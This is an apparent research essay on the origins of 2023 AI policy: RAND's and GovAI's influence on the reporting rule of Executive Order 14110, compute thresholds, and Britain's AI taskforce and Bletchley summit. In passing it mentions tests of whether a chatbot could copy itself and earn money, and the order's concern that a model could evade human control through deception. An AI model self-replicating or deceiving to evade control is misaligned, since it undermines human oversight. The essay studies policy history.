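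Brundage, an Oxford-linked researcher, was recommending such testing years before the White House took it up, and he worked at OpenAI, the company that did most to establish it. This is better evidence of influence than a shared employer alone. But OpenAI would probably have done some form of testing without him. It had worried publicly about dangerous AI, and Jack Clark, a former journalist who then ran its policy work, was also closely involved in the cautious release of GPT-2. Brundage may have led to earlier or more thorough tests.

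The opposite reply is that red-teaming came from defence and software, so neither Oxford nor the AI companies can take much credit for it. The American military used red teams in Cold War exercises. In the early 1970s an Air Force team broke into Multics, one of the most secure operating systems of its day, to show that it was not safe enough for secrets. The 2018 FHI report presented red-teaming as a lesson from cybersecurity.

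Officials could have learned the same lesson from cybersecurity, without reading the report. In the May 2023 briefing, the senior official said that red-teaming had been "very successful in cybersecurity" and that the government was working to adapt it to language models. Cybersecurity was Neuberger's field and part of Buchanan's. Buchanan had come from Georgetown's CSET, which Open Philanthropy largely funded, but his expertise did not depend on GovAI.

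The security tradition explains the testers' method better than it explains what they were looking for. Conventional security testers check whether an intruder can make a system do something its owner has forbidden, whereas dangerous-capability testers check what the system could do at all, even with its safeguards removed. Weapons experts would have thought to ask about pathogens, but they would have been much less likely to ask whether a chatbot could copy itself and earn money. That question came from people who worried about losing control of AI, and its most immediate source is ARC in Berkeley, working with OpenAI.

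Shevlane and his co-authors wanted tests to be linked to decisions. The July text left out that link, but it has since appeared in law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a California statute of September 2025 that requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing dangerous capabilities. The plan must state what precautions the developer will take when a model crosses a threshold.

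## The reporting rule in the October 2023 executive order

The commitments that companies made in July 2023 mostly let them decide what to disclose. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October, made part of that disclosure compulsory. The most specific claim of outside authorship also concerns this reporting rule. Politico reported, and Senator Ted Cruz later complained, that RAND had helped write the order.

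### What companies had to report

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government, on a continuing basis, about:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack;
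- who owned and held the weights of each model, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response.

Anyone who acquired, built or held a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This applied even to owners who trained no models, such as cloud companies.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These are four of the five subjects in the July commitments, in the same order, omitting only bias. The drafters almost certainly started from the July list, which seven companies had already accepted. So RAND did not supply all of section 4.2, even if it supplied much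 of it.

The order did not require companies to run any tests or to fix the problems that tests revealed. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that the duty to report would still push companies strongly towards testing and better security, because they would not want to look irresponsible to a regulator. That is plausible, though Lennart Heim was not a neutral observer, since he had asked the White House for a reporting rule in July 2023 as a research fellow at GovAI.

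The Commerce Department was supposed to decide which models and clusters the rule covered, and to keep the definitions up to date. In the meantime the order set three thresholds:

- more than 10^26 operations for training a model;
- more than 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA;
- a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, if its machines were in one data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

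The general training threshold of 10^26 operations was four or five times the roughly 2.2 × 10^25 that *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives for GPT-4. In February 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counted no publicly known model above the general threshold and one that appeared to pass the biological threshold. By April 2025 about two public models had passed 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), but President Trump had revoked the order that January. For most of the time it was in force, the general rule therefore applied mainly to companies' plans. Trump's June 2026 order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

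### The Defense Production Act

Biden could not create a licence without Congress, but he could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950. The order cites the act as a whole, but Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, infers that it relied on 50 USC 4555, which entitles the president to demand reports and inspect records, partly to study what an industry can do. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, the licence document of spring 2023, had already suggested this statute for the same purpose, calling it "a novel, though credible, use" of the law. According to the document, the law would cover tracking chips and "perhaps" training models, and the order used it for both.

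Mehra thinks the order went beyond the law. The act exists to secure supplies for national defence, and presidents have used it for military contracts, minerals and vaccines. Biden used it to collect information about a danger that had not yet appeared, without asking anyone to produce anything. Attorneys general from 20 states made a similar objection. The best reply is that, since the attacks of September 2001, the act's definition of national defence has included protecting critical infrastructure, which the order invokes. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had already made part of this argument. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny 2023), he told senators on 8 March that the government should identify AI computing hardware as critical infrastructure and consider tracking it, though he did not mention the act.

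The law the order relied on explains much of the rule's shape. A power to collect information can support a duty to report, but hardly a power to stop a training run. Even if the White House had received a complete licensing plan, its lawyers would probably have had to cut it down to something like section 4.2. Differences between the order and earlier, tougher proposals are therefore weak evidence against a connection between them.

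Another part of section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who trained large models on their machines. This extended a January 2021 order, from the last days of Trump's first term, which dealt with foreign hackers. The 2021 order rested on emergency powers against foreign threats, which is presumably why the checks did not extend to Americans. In July 2023, CNAS had recommended a narrower version of the 2021 approach for AI. So the idea of checking cloud customers came from government cybersecurity policy, and researchers adapted it.

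The definitions also show the clear influence of government lawyers. The order describes a "dual-use foundation model" as one that could pose a serious risk to security, "national economic security, national public health or safety". That phrase comes from the definition of critical infrastructure in the Patriot Act of 2001, which the order cites a few lines earlier. But one of the three dangers the order then lists is that a model might evade human control through deception, a typical concern of AI safety researchers. The July commitments had left deception out, so someone close to the drafting evidently put it back.

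### RAND's part in the drafting

In October 2023, before the order appeared, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's work had "informed" export controls and an important executive action, which he expected the White House to take the following week. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes the remark. Matheny knew roughly when the order was coming, which is good evidence that RAND had access but weaker evidence of authorship. "Informed" is vague, and a chief executive has an obvious reason to tell staff that their work matters.

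Politico went further that December, reporting that RAND's senior information scientist (Jeff Alstott's title) and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting rule. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. The source for both statements is Cruz's letter to Matheny of 13 September 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published.

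The two accounts are closer than Cruz suggested when he accused RAND of trying to minimise its work. If RAND sent officials a written version of the reporting clause early on, it provided both a substantial draft and an initial recommendation. It would help to know when RAND's text arrived and how much of it survived, but neither account establishes this.

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the committee, asked RAND to explain its role in detail by 27 September and to name everyone who had advised the government on the order. RAND does not seem to have published an answer. The letter adds little evidence, because Cruz relied on Politico for his account of the drafting and made stronger claims than Politico had. He wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND helped to draft the order, apparently meaning Matheny's remark to staff, which was neither public nor about drafting. He also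 wrote that the order let officials monitor all companies developing an AI model, although its general threshold was above every model then known. His larger argument was that the Biden administration wanted to use AI rules to censor speech, with RAND as an experienced helper, and an outsize role for RAND suited that argument.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). But he was responding to a story about how the White House had hired him, and an official who answers only to the president can still copy a paragraph from a think tank.

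### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz's most testable claim is that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" that a RAND official had made to Congress. The official, Alstott, made them to a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023) on 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed the order. Cruz's footnote cites the two documents without comparing them.

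| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 of the order did | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check who runs very large computations on them | Required reports on larger clusters; called for rules on foreign customers | Duty to report; customer checks only for foreigners |
| Require good security for models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Required reports on security, with the same threshold | Duty to report |
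| Require independent assessments before training, during it and before release; possibly hold back unsafe models | Required reports on companies' own tests; told agencies to build testing tools and study further rules | Duty to report; no power to block |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | Created no safe harbour | None |
| Require sellers of gene-synthesis services and machines to check their customers | Told officials to write a framework that encouraged screening of customers | Encouragement, with a condition on research funding |
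| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Put the screening of sequences in the same framework, with no set length | Encouragement, with a condition on research funding |

Cruz was right about five of the six recommendations if "captures" means that the order dealt with the same subjects, but the order did not fully do what Alstott asked in any of them. It came closest with the duty to report clusters, but that is only one of the three things in his first recommendation, and the order applied it to fewer clusters than he wanted.

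The order's reporting rule differs most from Alstott's third recommendation, an independent assessment that he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Under his plan, the government could have stopped the release of a model that an assessor found unsafe. Under the order, as under the July commitments, a company could report that its model was unsafe and still release it.

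The two recommendations on gene synthesis matter less than they seem to. The order told officials to build on existing government guidance, so the government already had a policy on the subject before Alstott testified. The funding condition had some force, because agencies that funded life-sciences research had to require researchers to buy from suppliers that followed the framework, but privately funded laboratories could still buy from any supplier.

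### The cluster threshold in chips

Alstott measured clusters by the number of chips, whereas the order measured them by speed. A leading AI chip in 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. The order's threshold therefore works out as:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 10^5, or 100,000 chips

The threshold of 100,000 chips is ten times Alstott's figure and a hundred times the 1,000 chips in the licence document. The same chips are about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which would lower the threshold to 50,000 chips.

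At full theoretical speed, 10,000 such chips perform 10^19 operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take them 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. Real training might reach 40% of that speed, in which case the run would take nine or ten months. Alstott's threshold is therefore close to the size of the smallest cluster that could finish a reportable run within a year. A cluster at the order's threshold could finish the same run in twelve days at full speed, or about a month in practice.

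Under the order, a company could have trained a reportable model on a cluster that nobody had to report, though it would still have had to report the training run. But the main argument for tracking hardware, at least in the licence document, was that some developers might not declare their training runs. The order's hardware threshold would have missed most of the clusters they could have used for an undeclared run.

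It is unclear why the order's figure was so much higher. Officials may have wanted fewer reports, cloud companies may have objected, or somebody may have made the conversion carelessly. If RAND drafted this clause, it does not seem to have decided the final wording.

### Where 10^26 came from

The training threshold matches Alstott's exactly, but it has a longer history than his testimony.

| Date in 2023 | Text | Threshold for training | What the threshold was for |
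|---|---|---|---|
| Probably April | Licence document | 10^27 "bit operations" | Licence to train |
| 22 June | Matheny's House testimony | 10^26 operations | Report to the government |
| 6 July | Paper on frontier AI regulation | 10^26 operations, in a footnote | First way to pick out possible frontier models |
| 7 July | GovAI's submission to the White House | "a certain threshold" | Report to the government |
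| 20 July | CNAS submission to the White House | 10^27 "bit operations" | Identify the next generation of models |
| 19 September | Alstott | 10^26 operations | Security requirements |
| 30 October | Executive order | 10^26 operations | Report to the government |

The April figure is numerically ten times the later one, but the two are in different units. The licence document does not define a bit operation. CNAS defines it by reference to American export controls on chips, which multiply the number of operations by the length in bits of the numbers involved. One multiplication of two 16-bit numbers therefore counts as 16 bit operations. By that definition, 10^27 bit operations equal about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations for a model trained with 16-bit numbers, and 1.25 × 10^26 for one trained with 8-bit numbers, so the conversion depends on how a company trains its model. The order avoided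 this problem by counting every operation once, whatever its length.

The licence document probably used the same definition. It describes 10^27 bit operations as "just beyond the current frontier". With 16-bit numbers, that is about three times the estimate for GPT-4, which fits the description. If the figure meant ordinary operations, it would be about 45 times the estimate, which fits less well. So the April and October thresholds were roughly the same, though the October one was slightly less strict for most models.

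Matheny's (2023) House testimony, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, is the first text in the table to state the threshold as 10^26. He asked Congress to require companies to report large clusters, training runs and trained models, and suggested thresholds of 1,000 chips, 10^26 operations and 100 billion parameters. The licence document has the same figures for chips and parameters, and nearly the same figure for training after converting the units. This makes it more likely that the document came from RAND, as the match with Alstott's April e-mail had already suggested. Three matching figures are much harder to explain by chance than the shared phrase about proliferation.

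Matheny's June testimony is also closer to the order than the testimony Cruz cited from Alstott, who worked under Matheny, so it would have supported Cruz's case better. Section 4.2 requires reports on clusters, training and the weights of finished models, and Matheny had asked for reports on much the same three things. Alstott mostly asked for security measures and assessments, which the order did not impose.

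The number alone is weak evidence of a common source, though. The largest known models in 2023 had taken a few times 10^25 operations to train, so anyone who wanted a round number just above them would have chosen 10^26. *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the order's threshold arbitrary, and the exact figure is, but the paper overlooks this reason for choosing it. The Americans all set the threshold above every existing model, while the European Union proposed 10^25, which would have covered a model of GPT-4's estimated size. The Americans' shared decision is somewhat better evidence of a common source than the number, but it was also the politically easy choice, since no company had to report a product already on sale.

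The July paper's footnote cites outside estimates for the 10^26 figure and presents it as probably more than any model had used. The paper appeared two weeks after Matheny testified, but it had been through a workshop and several rounds of comments, so the figure may have been settled before he used it in public. Tim Fist of CNAS co-wrote both this paper and the CNAS submission, which used 10^27 bit operations two weeks later. Apparently the same people used both units for about the same threshold. The dates do not show whether RAND took the threshold from Fist and his co-authors, they took it from RAND, or everyone took it from the same estimates of how large GPT-4 was.

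The order's separate threshold of 10^23 for biological models does not seem to come from any of the other texts in the table, so whoever added it was not simply copying earlier proposals. The July paper deliberately left narrow models out of its definition. Alstott worried a great deal about biology but proposed rules for gene synthesis rather than for biological models.

The general threshold has outlasted the order. A later American framework on access to AI technology also used it, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes it as having become a standard for extra scrutiny. If RAND did suggest the threshold, it may prove a more lasting contribution than the rule.

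### Whether the testimony echoed a draft

Cruz's comparison implies that the White House adopted a proposal from Alstott, but the timing makes this doubtful. When the White House announced the company commitments on 21 July, it said that it was already developing an executive order. The order runs to 36 pages of the Federal Register and assigns tasks to most of the government. Officials had probably written much of it by the time Alstott testified.

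He may have been giving senators a public version of advice that RAND had already sent to the White House. In that case the similarities are evidence of RAND's influence, although the testimony itself changed nothing. Or he may have seen a draft of the order and recommended what he knew was coming, perhaps to build support for it in Congress. The similarities would then show only that he was well informed.

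Two points favor the first explanation. RAND had put the 10^26 threshold before Congress in June, so Alstott did not need a White House draft to find it. His cluster threshold also differs from the order's by a factor of ten, which would be odd if he had been working from a late draft. He could still have seen an early one. RAND and the White House may also have exchanged text several times, in which case even the people involved might struggle to say who contributed what.

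### The reporting rule without RAND

The White House science office received another proposal on 7 July, when GovAI answered its request for ideas. *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) recommended, without giving a figure, that developers report training runs above a threshold. It also recommended that sellers of computing power check their largest customers. As a first step, it suggested a voluntary pilot with companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, a much milder measure than an order under a defence law.

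CNAS answered the same request. Its researchers wanted the government to track data centres that could train frontier models, and suggested one threshold in total operations for models and another in operations per second for cloud computing. The order has the same structure. RAND's testimony used the number of chips instead, so CNAS is the better match for the form of the cluster rule.

These two submissions are not independent sources. Anderljung worked on GovAI's and Fist on CNAS's, and both cite, as forthcoming, the July paper that the two men had co-written. Their shared background is older than that paper. GovAI's submission cites an unpublished version of "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence", seven months before it came out, and CNAS's cites a March 2023 research paper on verifying large training runs by monitoring chips. People at RAND could easily have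 read such work.

Oxford-linked researchers can reasonably claim to have helped develop the general idea that governments should watch large training runs, but their claim to the order's text is much weaker. GovAI's submission reached the White House two weeks after Matheny's testimony and contained less that officials could use directly.

Without RAND, the White House would probably still have considered a reporting rule, since two other groups had recommended one by the end of July, but it might not have found a way to impose one. CNAS looked mainly to Congress and to conditions in government contracts. The licence document had identified a usable law by about April. If RAND wrote that document, the legal basis is the part of the rule for which RAND deserves most credit. Even that credit is uncertain, because the Commerce Department had long used the same law to survey industries, and its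 lawyers could have thought of it themselves.

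## Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

Britain's part of the 2023 agenda is harder to trace than Biden's executive order because Britain issued no order and passed no law on frontier AI that year. Rishi Sunak's government instead set up a testing body and hosted an international summit, and ministers seem to have decided on both in conversations that left few documents.

British policy also changed less than British rhetoric. Shortly before the summit, Sunak complained that only the companies were testing their models and said nobody should rely on them "marking their own homework". But Ritchie and colleagues note that in the same speech he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", so the government kept the light-touch approach of its March white paper. The government did make four new decisions, and the evidence points to different people for each. It created a taskforce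 on large models, turned it towards safety, called a summit, and devoted the summit to extreme risks.

### A taskforce for growth

Ministers first announced the taskforce slightly before the white paper, in the Integrated Review Refresh, a paper on foreign and defence policy that RUSI's *How Refreshing?* dates to 13 March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 a day later, so the open letter calling for a pause on training models larger than GPT-4 can't have prompted the taskforce.

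The likeliest source of the taskforce idea is the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government. In December 2022, the council's draft memo *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022) urged ministers to build "national and sovereign capability" in language models so that Britain would not depend on overseas companies. It also proposed that the public sector become an early customer and use its purchases to build up British firms. In April 2023, the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* promised money for "sovereign" capabilities and for public service procurement. "Sovereign capability" is a common phrase in Whitehall, so the shared wording proves little, but its combination with procurement is better evidence. The council didn't claim to have caused the taskforce, though its briefing that month, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), recalled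 the December advice and welcomed the government's decision.

In the April announcement, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of AI systems. But officials presented safety mainly as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public so that they would use AI more. In *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pieters (2023) took the main motive to be economic growth. This is only one person's reading, but it fits badly with the idea that effective altruists had planned a safety body from the start.

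The council's April briefing also contains an early British proposal for state testing, written a month before *Model evaluation for extreme risks* appeared. Five members, led by the Cambridge computer scientist Neil Lawrence, listed seven things that a national capability should do, beginning with a "proving ground" for rigorous tests of foundation models before deployment. They mainly wanted to know how well the models worked and where they failed, and they thought that such models lacked the kind of intelligence expected of humans. The concern that a model could escape human control came from elsewhere. The council itself was short-lived. On 12 September Lawrence told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee about his time on the council "when it existed" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

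### The Downing Street meeting of 24 May

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The four issued a joint statement that day, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described the meeting based on accounts from two people who knew about it. The statement and the article differ on who was persuading whom.

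| Subject | Joint statement, 24 May 2023 | Ritchie and colleagues, 2025 | TIME, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risks | Both sides discussed "existential threats" | The company heads discussed how severe the risk was | Sunak raised the risks, which surprised his visitors |
| A summit | No mention | The company heads argued that Britain could lead one | Sunak invited them to one that Britain was already planning |
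| Access to models | No mention, though the companies would "work closely" with the taskforce | No mention | Sunak got each company to agree to it |

TIME's sources recalled that Sunak asked why the three had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but the Center for AI Safety did not release that statement until 30 May, after the meeting. Sunak may have known of it in advance, since the organisers must have collected signatures before publication. Alternatively, the sources may have merged two memories after twenty months. If so, they could also have misremembered who raised which points.

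The dates favour TIME's account of the summit, though. Sunak announced it on 7 June while visiting Washington, where he and Biden agreed to work together on AI safety. That was only two weeks after 24 May, a short time to hear of an idea, adopt it and bring it to the American president, so officials had probably begun planning earlier. The idea was also not new in Westminster. Ritchie and colleagues point out that a Lords committee proposed a global summit in London on the ethics of AI in 2018.

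The company heads may still have mattered. A summit on frontier AI would have been nearly pointless without them, so their support made it easier to go ahead. They may also have encouraged the idea in earlier conversations.

The three company heads have a better claim to credit for the change in the taskforce's purpose. In April the government had promised pilots in public services within six months. The joint statement of 24 May said the taskforce would "advance approaches to AI safety" that would inform international ones. By 18 June the government was putting safety research first, and the companies had promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. The company heads met the prime minister in person during the eight weeks when the purpose changed. No researcher linked to GovAI or FHI is recorded as meeting him in that period.

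In the negotiations that followed, officials asked for the models' weights, the companies' most valuable property. They probably would not have done so if they were simply following the companies' wishes. The companies refused and the officials gave way. TIME reports that the officials put good relations with the companies first because they did not want to risk losing access.

Sunak's own recollections now call for some care, because a paid post with Anthropic gives him a reason to describe the companies kindly. He sought official advice in 2025 on becoming a senior adviser there, according to ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025). A job two years later can't explain a decision in 2023.

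### Why Sunak chose extreme risks

Sunak was open about wanting a world role, saying in June that Britain should be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described a country struggling for relevance after Brexit and a prime minister who hoped to attract technology companies and needed to improve his image before an election. The electoral motive seems the weaker one. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, called the summit "a big play by the prime minister" but thought voters were unlikely to notice it, though Sunak may have expected them to.

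Ambition explains why Sunak wanted a summit, but not why he chose existential risk over jobs or disinformation as its subject. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak chose it to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7. The joint statement gives this some support, since in it Sunak referred to the G7's agreement on AI safety and to Britain's work in other international forums. White was defending the summit on the eve of its opening, when critics were saying that it served the companies, so he had a reason to prefer a diplomatic explanation. I still find his explanation plausible, because a middle-sized country that wants to lead has to find a subject that larger powers have not already taken.

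But Sunak could hardly have chosen extinction as the subject if nobody respectable had been talking about it. Dragoș Tudorache, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on its AI law, said that Sunak began to warn seriously about AI only after the pause letter in March. Until then, he said, everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". Tudorache was defending a rival approach to regulation, but the official texts fit his chronology. The phrase "existential threats" appears in the May statement but not in the April announcement. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter when he argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe.

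Both the letter and the extinction statement came from American nonprofits. Bostrom's work at Oxford had helped make such fears familiar over the previous decade, so FHI may deserve some indirect credit. That is a much weaker claim than one about advice to ministers in spring 2023.

### Matt Clifford and Ian Hogarth

Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research, probably had the best-documented role throughout. The April announcement named him as an adviser on the taskforce until it had a permanent chair. TIME reported that he helped design the taskforce that spring and was on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI firms. Ritchie and colleagues say he then led the preparations for the summit. He was therefore in post when the taskforce changed direction and when Sunak announced the summit, but his advice on either remains private.

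The companies would deserve much more of the credit if Clifford was a channel for them than if he was an adviser with views of his own, and it is hard to say which he was. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, pointed out that Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First. They did so in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022. The investments show a relationship and a possible conflict of interest, but they don't show that he took his views on safety from Hassabis. He could have formed them by watching the industry for years.

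The government named Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce on 18 June, eleven days after Sunak announced the summit, so he was not yet an official when the government decided to hold it. He was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He had also signed the pause letter and written that "we are not powerless" to slow the race towards very powerful AI. Ministers would probably not have picked him to run a scheme for growth, so his appointment is good evidence that their priorities had already changed.

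His evidence to the Lords committee in September suggests where his concern came from. He said that the computing power available to a model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade, and that investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion. He described a race between companies and between countries, and when asked whether the technology was overhyped or underhyped, he said the latter. These are an investor's arguments, and he cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton on the importance of computing power. He could have read Oxford research as well, but the official notice of his appointment mentions a visiting post at University College London and none at FHI or GovAI. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or tools for making them safe.

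### Oxford-linked advisers before and after the decisions

The best evidence for Oxford-linked influence is the memos and secondments that GovAI reported for 2023. GovAI did not name the secondees or give dates. The technology department, which borrowed the staff, was created only in February 2023, so a secondee could have arrived in time for the decisions of April to June. But GovAI wrote that the secondments provided "implementation capacity", which sounds more like help carrying out a policy than choosing one. GovAI was writing for supporters and had good reason to claim credit for the decision to hold a summit if it could.

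Six of the seven items of published policy advice that GovAI listed for the fifteen months from January 2023 were for American institutions. The British one responded to a review of computing resources, and its first author was Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, and Lennart Heim wrote a post on what the summit should try to accomplish, but this advice was useful only after the decision to hold a summit. GovAI's unpublished memos may have mattered more, but without dates they aren't evidence that it influenced the decisions made that spring.

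| Person | Tie to Oxford | Government role | Relation to the decisions of April to June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markus Anderljung | GovAI | On loan to the Cabinet Office for much of 2022 | Before them |
| Unnamed secondees | GovAI | On loan to the technology department in 2023 | Unknown |
| Jade Leung | Senior staff at GovAI before she joined OpenAI | Chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute from October 2023 | After them |

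Anderljung's secondment had little immediate effect on policy. Leung left OpenAI for the AI Safety Institute four months after Sunak announced the summit (Perrigo, 2024, *Jade Leung*). The rest of the technical team came late too. When the taskforce became the institute on 2 November, officials said they had spent four months building the team (UK Government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*), which means recruitment began around the start of July.

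These people can therefore claim credit for the institute's considerable work, but not for the decisions that led to it. In June, according to TIME, officials in Downing Street did not yet know whether "early or priority access" meant models running on secure government computers or just a link to a company's website, where the company could watch the tests. Officials gave up on getting the models' weights once it was clear that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. The companies agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch.

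Without technical staff, Sunak could have made little use of the access he had been promised. It is less clear how much credit Oxford deserves for that technical capacity, since the institute also hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and security officials worked on the tests. Without Leung, the institute would have needed another technical leader. With £100 million and the prime minister's backing, it would probably have found one, though perhaps more slowly.

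### Politico's account and the replies

On 14 September 2023 Politico published Laurie Clarke's article "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans". Clarke linked Sunak's shift towards AI safety with people who fear an AI catastrophe and with the effective altruism movement. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, later cited the article when it argued that fears about extinction had drawn attention away from the harm AI companies already do.

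Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) added details about Paul Christiano, who had joined the taskforce and whose Alignment Research Center was one of the government's technical partners for the summit. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Christiano worked at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to the foundation and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's centre. The technology department did not answer when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

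These were fair questions about conflicts of interest, but they are weaker as an explanation of the change in policy. The government began to build its technical team in the summer, after Sunak had announced the summit, so the partners officials chose for that work can't have caused the decision unless they were already advising ministers in the spring. The ties Byline Times described were also to organisations in California, OpenAI and a centre in Berkeley, not to FHI or GovAI.

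Defenders of the summit mostly justified its subject and did not discuss who had suggested it. Hassabis said that nobody should wait until "the eve of AGI" to discuss the risks of artificial general intelligence, but he had attended the May meeting and was not a neutral witness. White's explanation about the G7 is a more direct reply, because it gives the government its own reason for choosing extreme risks.

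People often count two other British groups as part of the Oxford network, though neither belonged to FHI or GovAI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is part of the University of Cambridge, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Ritchie and colleagues describe as its executive director, signed the pause letter. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a London think tank. Oxford should not automatically get credit for the two groups' work, but they were not fully independent of Oxford. Whittlestone and the Cambridge researcher Shahar Avin helped write the July paper on frontier AI regulation with GovAI staff, so an official who consulted all three groups might have heard much the same opinion three times.

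Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) collected the views of ten University of Oxford academics after the meeting, and they were divided. Robert Trager, another co-author of the July paper, praised the new institute as a "real show of leadership". Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute complained that the focus on frontier AI had pushed aside years of research on the harms of existing systems. The philosopher Carissa Véliz wanted technology executives to be less prominent because of their financial interests.

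Felipe Thomaz, who teaches marketing at Oxford, attributed the summit's agreement on testing to a successful year-long lobbying effort by the largest firms, which he said wanted to keep out small competitors. But he assumed that companies would now need government approval before they released a model. The agreement was voluntary and required no such approval, so it was much less of a barrier to small competitors than he supposed.

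## Shared careers and funders

The people who advised ministers, senators and the White House in 2023 worked for many institutions, but some had been colleagues for years, and one foundation had paid for much of their work. If a think tank and a White House adviser both favour a reporting rule, they count as two sources only if each would have favoured it without the other.

### Careers across the four sources

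Most of the links between the supposed sources run through seven people.

| Person | Tie to FHI or GovAI | Later posts |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | On FHI's governance team at its launch in 2017; Oxford doctorate in 2019 | OpenAI; Britain's AI Safety Institute from October 2023 |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Led a GovAI report in 2020 | OpenAI |
| Miles Brundage | At FHI until 2018 | OpenAI from 2018 |
| Jason Matheny | Worked at Oxford, probably at FHI, in or after 2008 | Director of IARPA, 2015–2018; CSET from 2019; White House, March 2021 to June 2022; RAND from July 2022 |
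| Remco Zwetsloot | Uncertain | OpenAI, as a contractor; CSET from 2019; Horizon from 2022 |
| Ben Buchanan | None known | CSET; White House from 2021 |
| Jeff Alstott | None known | Biden White House; RAND |

The three who went to OpenAI are the best evidence that Oxford trained people for other institutions. Leung had studied civil engineering and environmental policy before she wrote her Oxford doctorate on who would govern AI. Sandberg credits O'Keefe and others, including Leung, with the "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share extreme profits. But that proposal was about distributing wealth, so it is weak evidence that they brought ideas about licences or testing to OpenAI.

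OpenAI already knew Brundage's work when it hired him. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who both worked there at the time, were among his co-authors on the 2018 report about malicious uses of AI.

Sam Altman had called for regulating AI before OpenAI existed, so none of the three can have given him the idea. In his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he also wrote that regulation would need a new agency. He suggested that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and that outsiders review some of the code.

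Matheny connects more of the sources than anyone else, and his tie to Oxford is the hardest to interpret. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) that accompanied his House testimony says he worked for Oxford University before joining IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, but does not name a department. FHI is the most likely, because its website lists *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction* (2008), an article he wrote with Anders Sandberg and Milan Ćirković.

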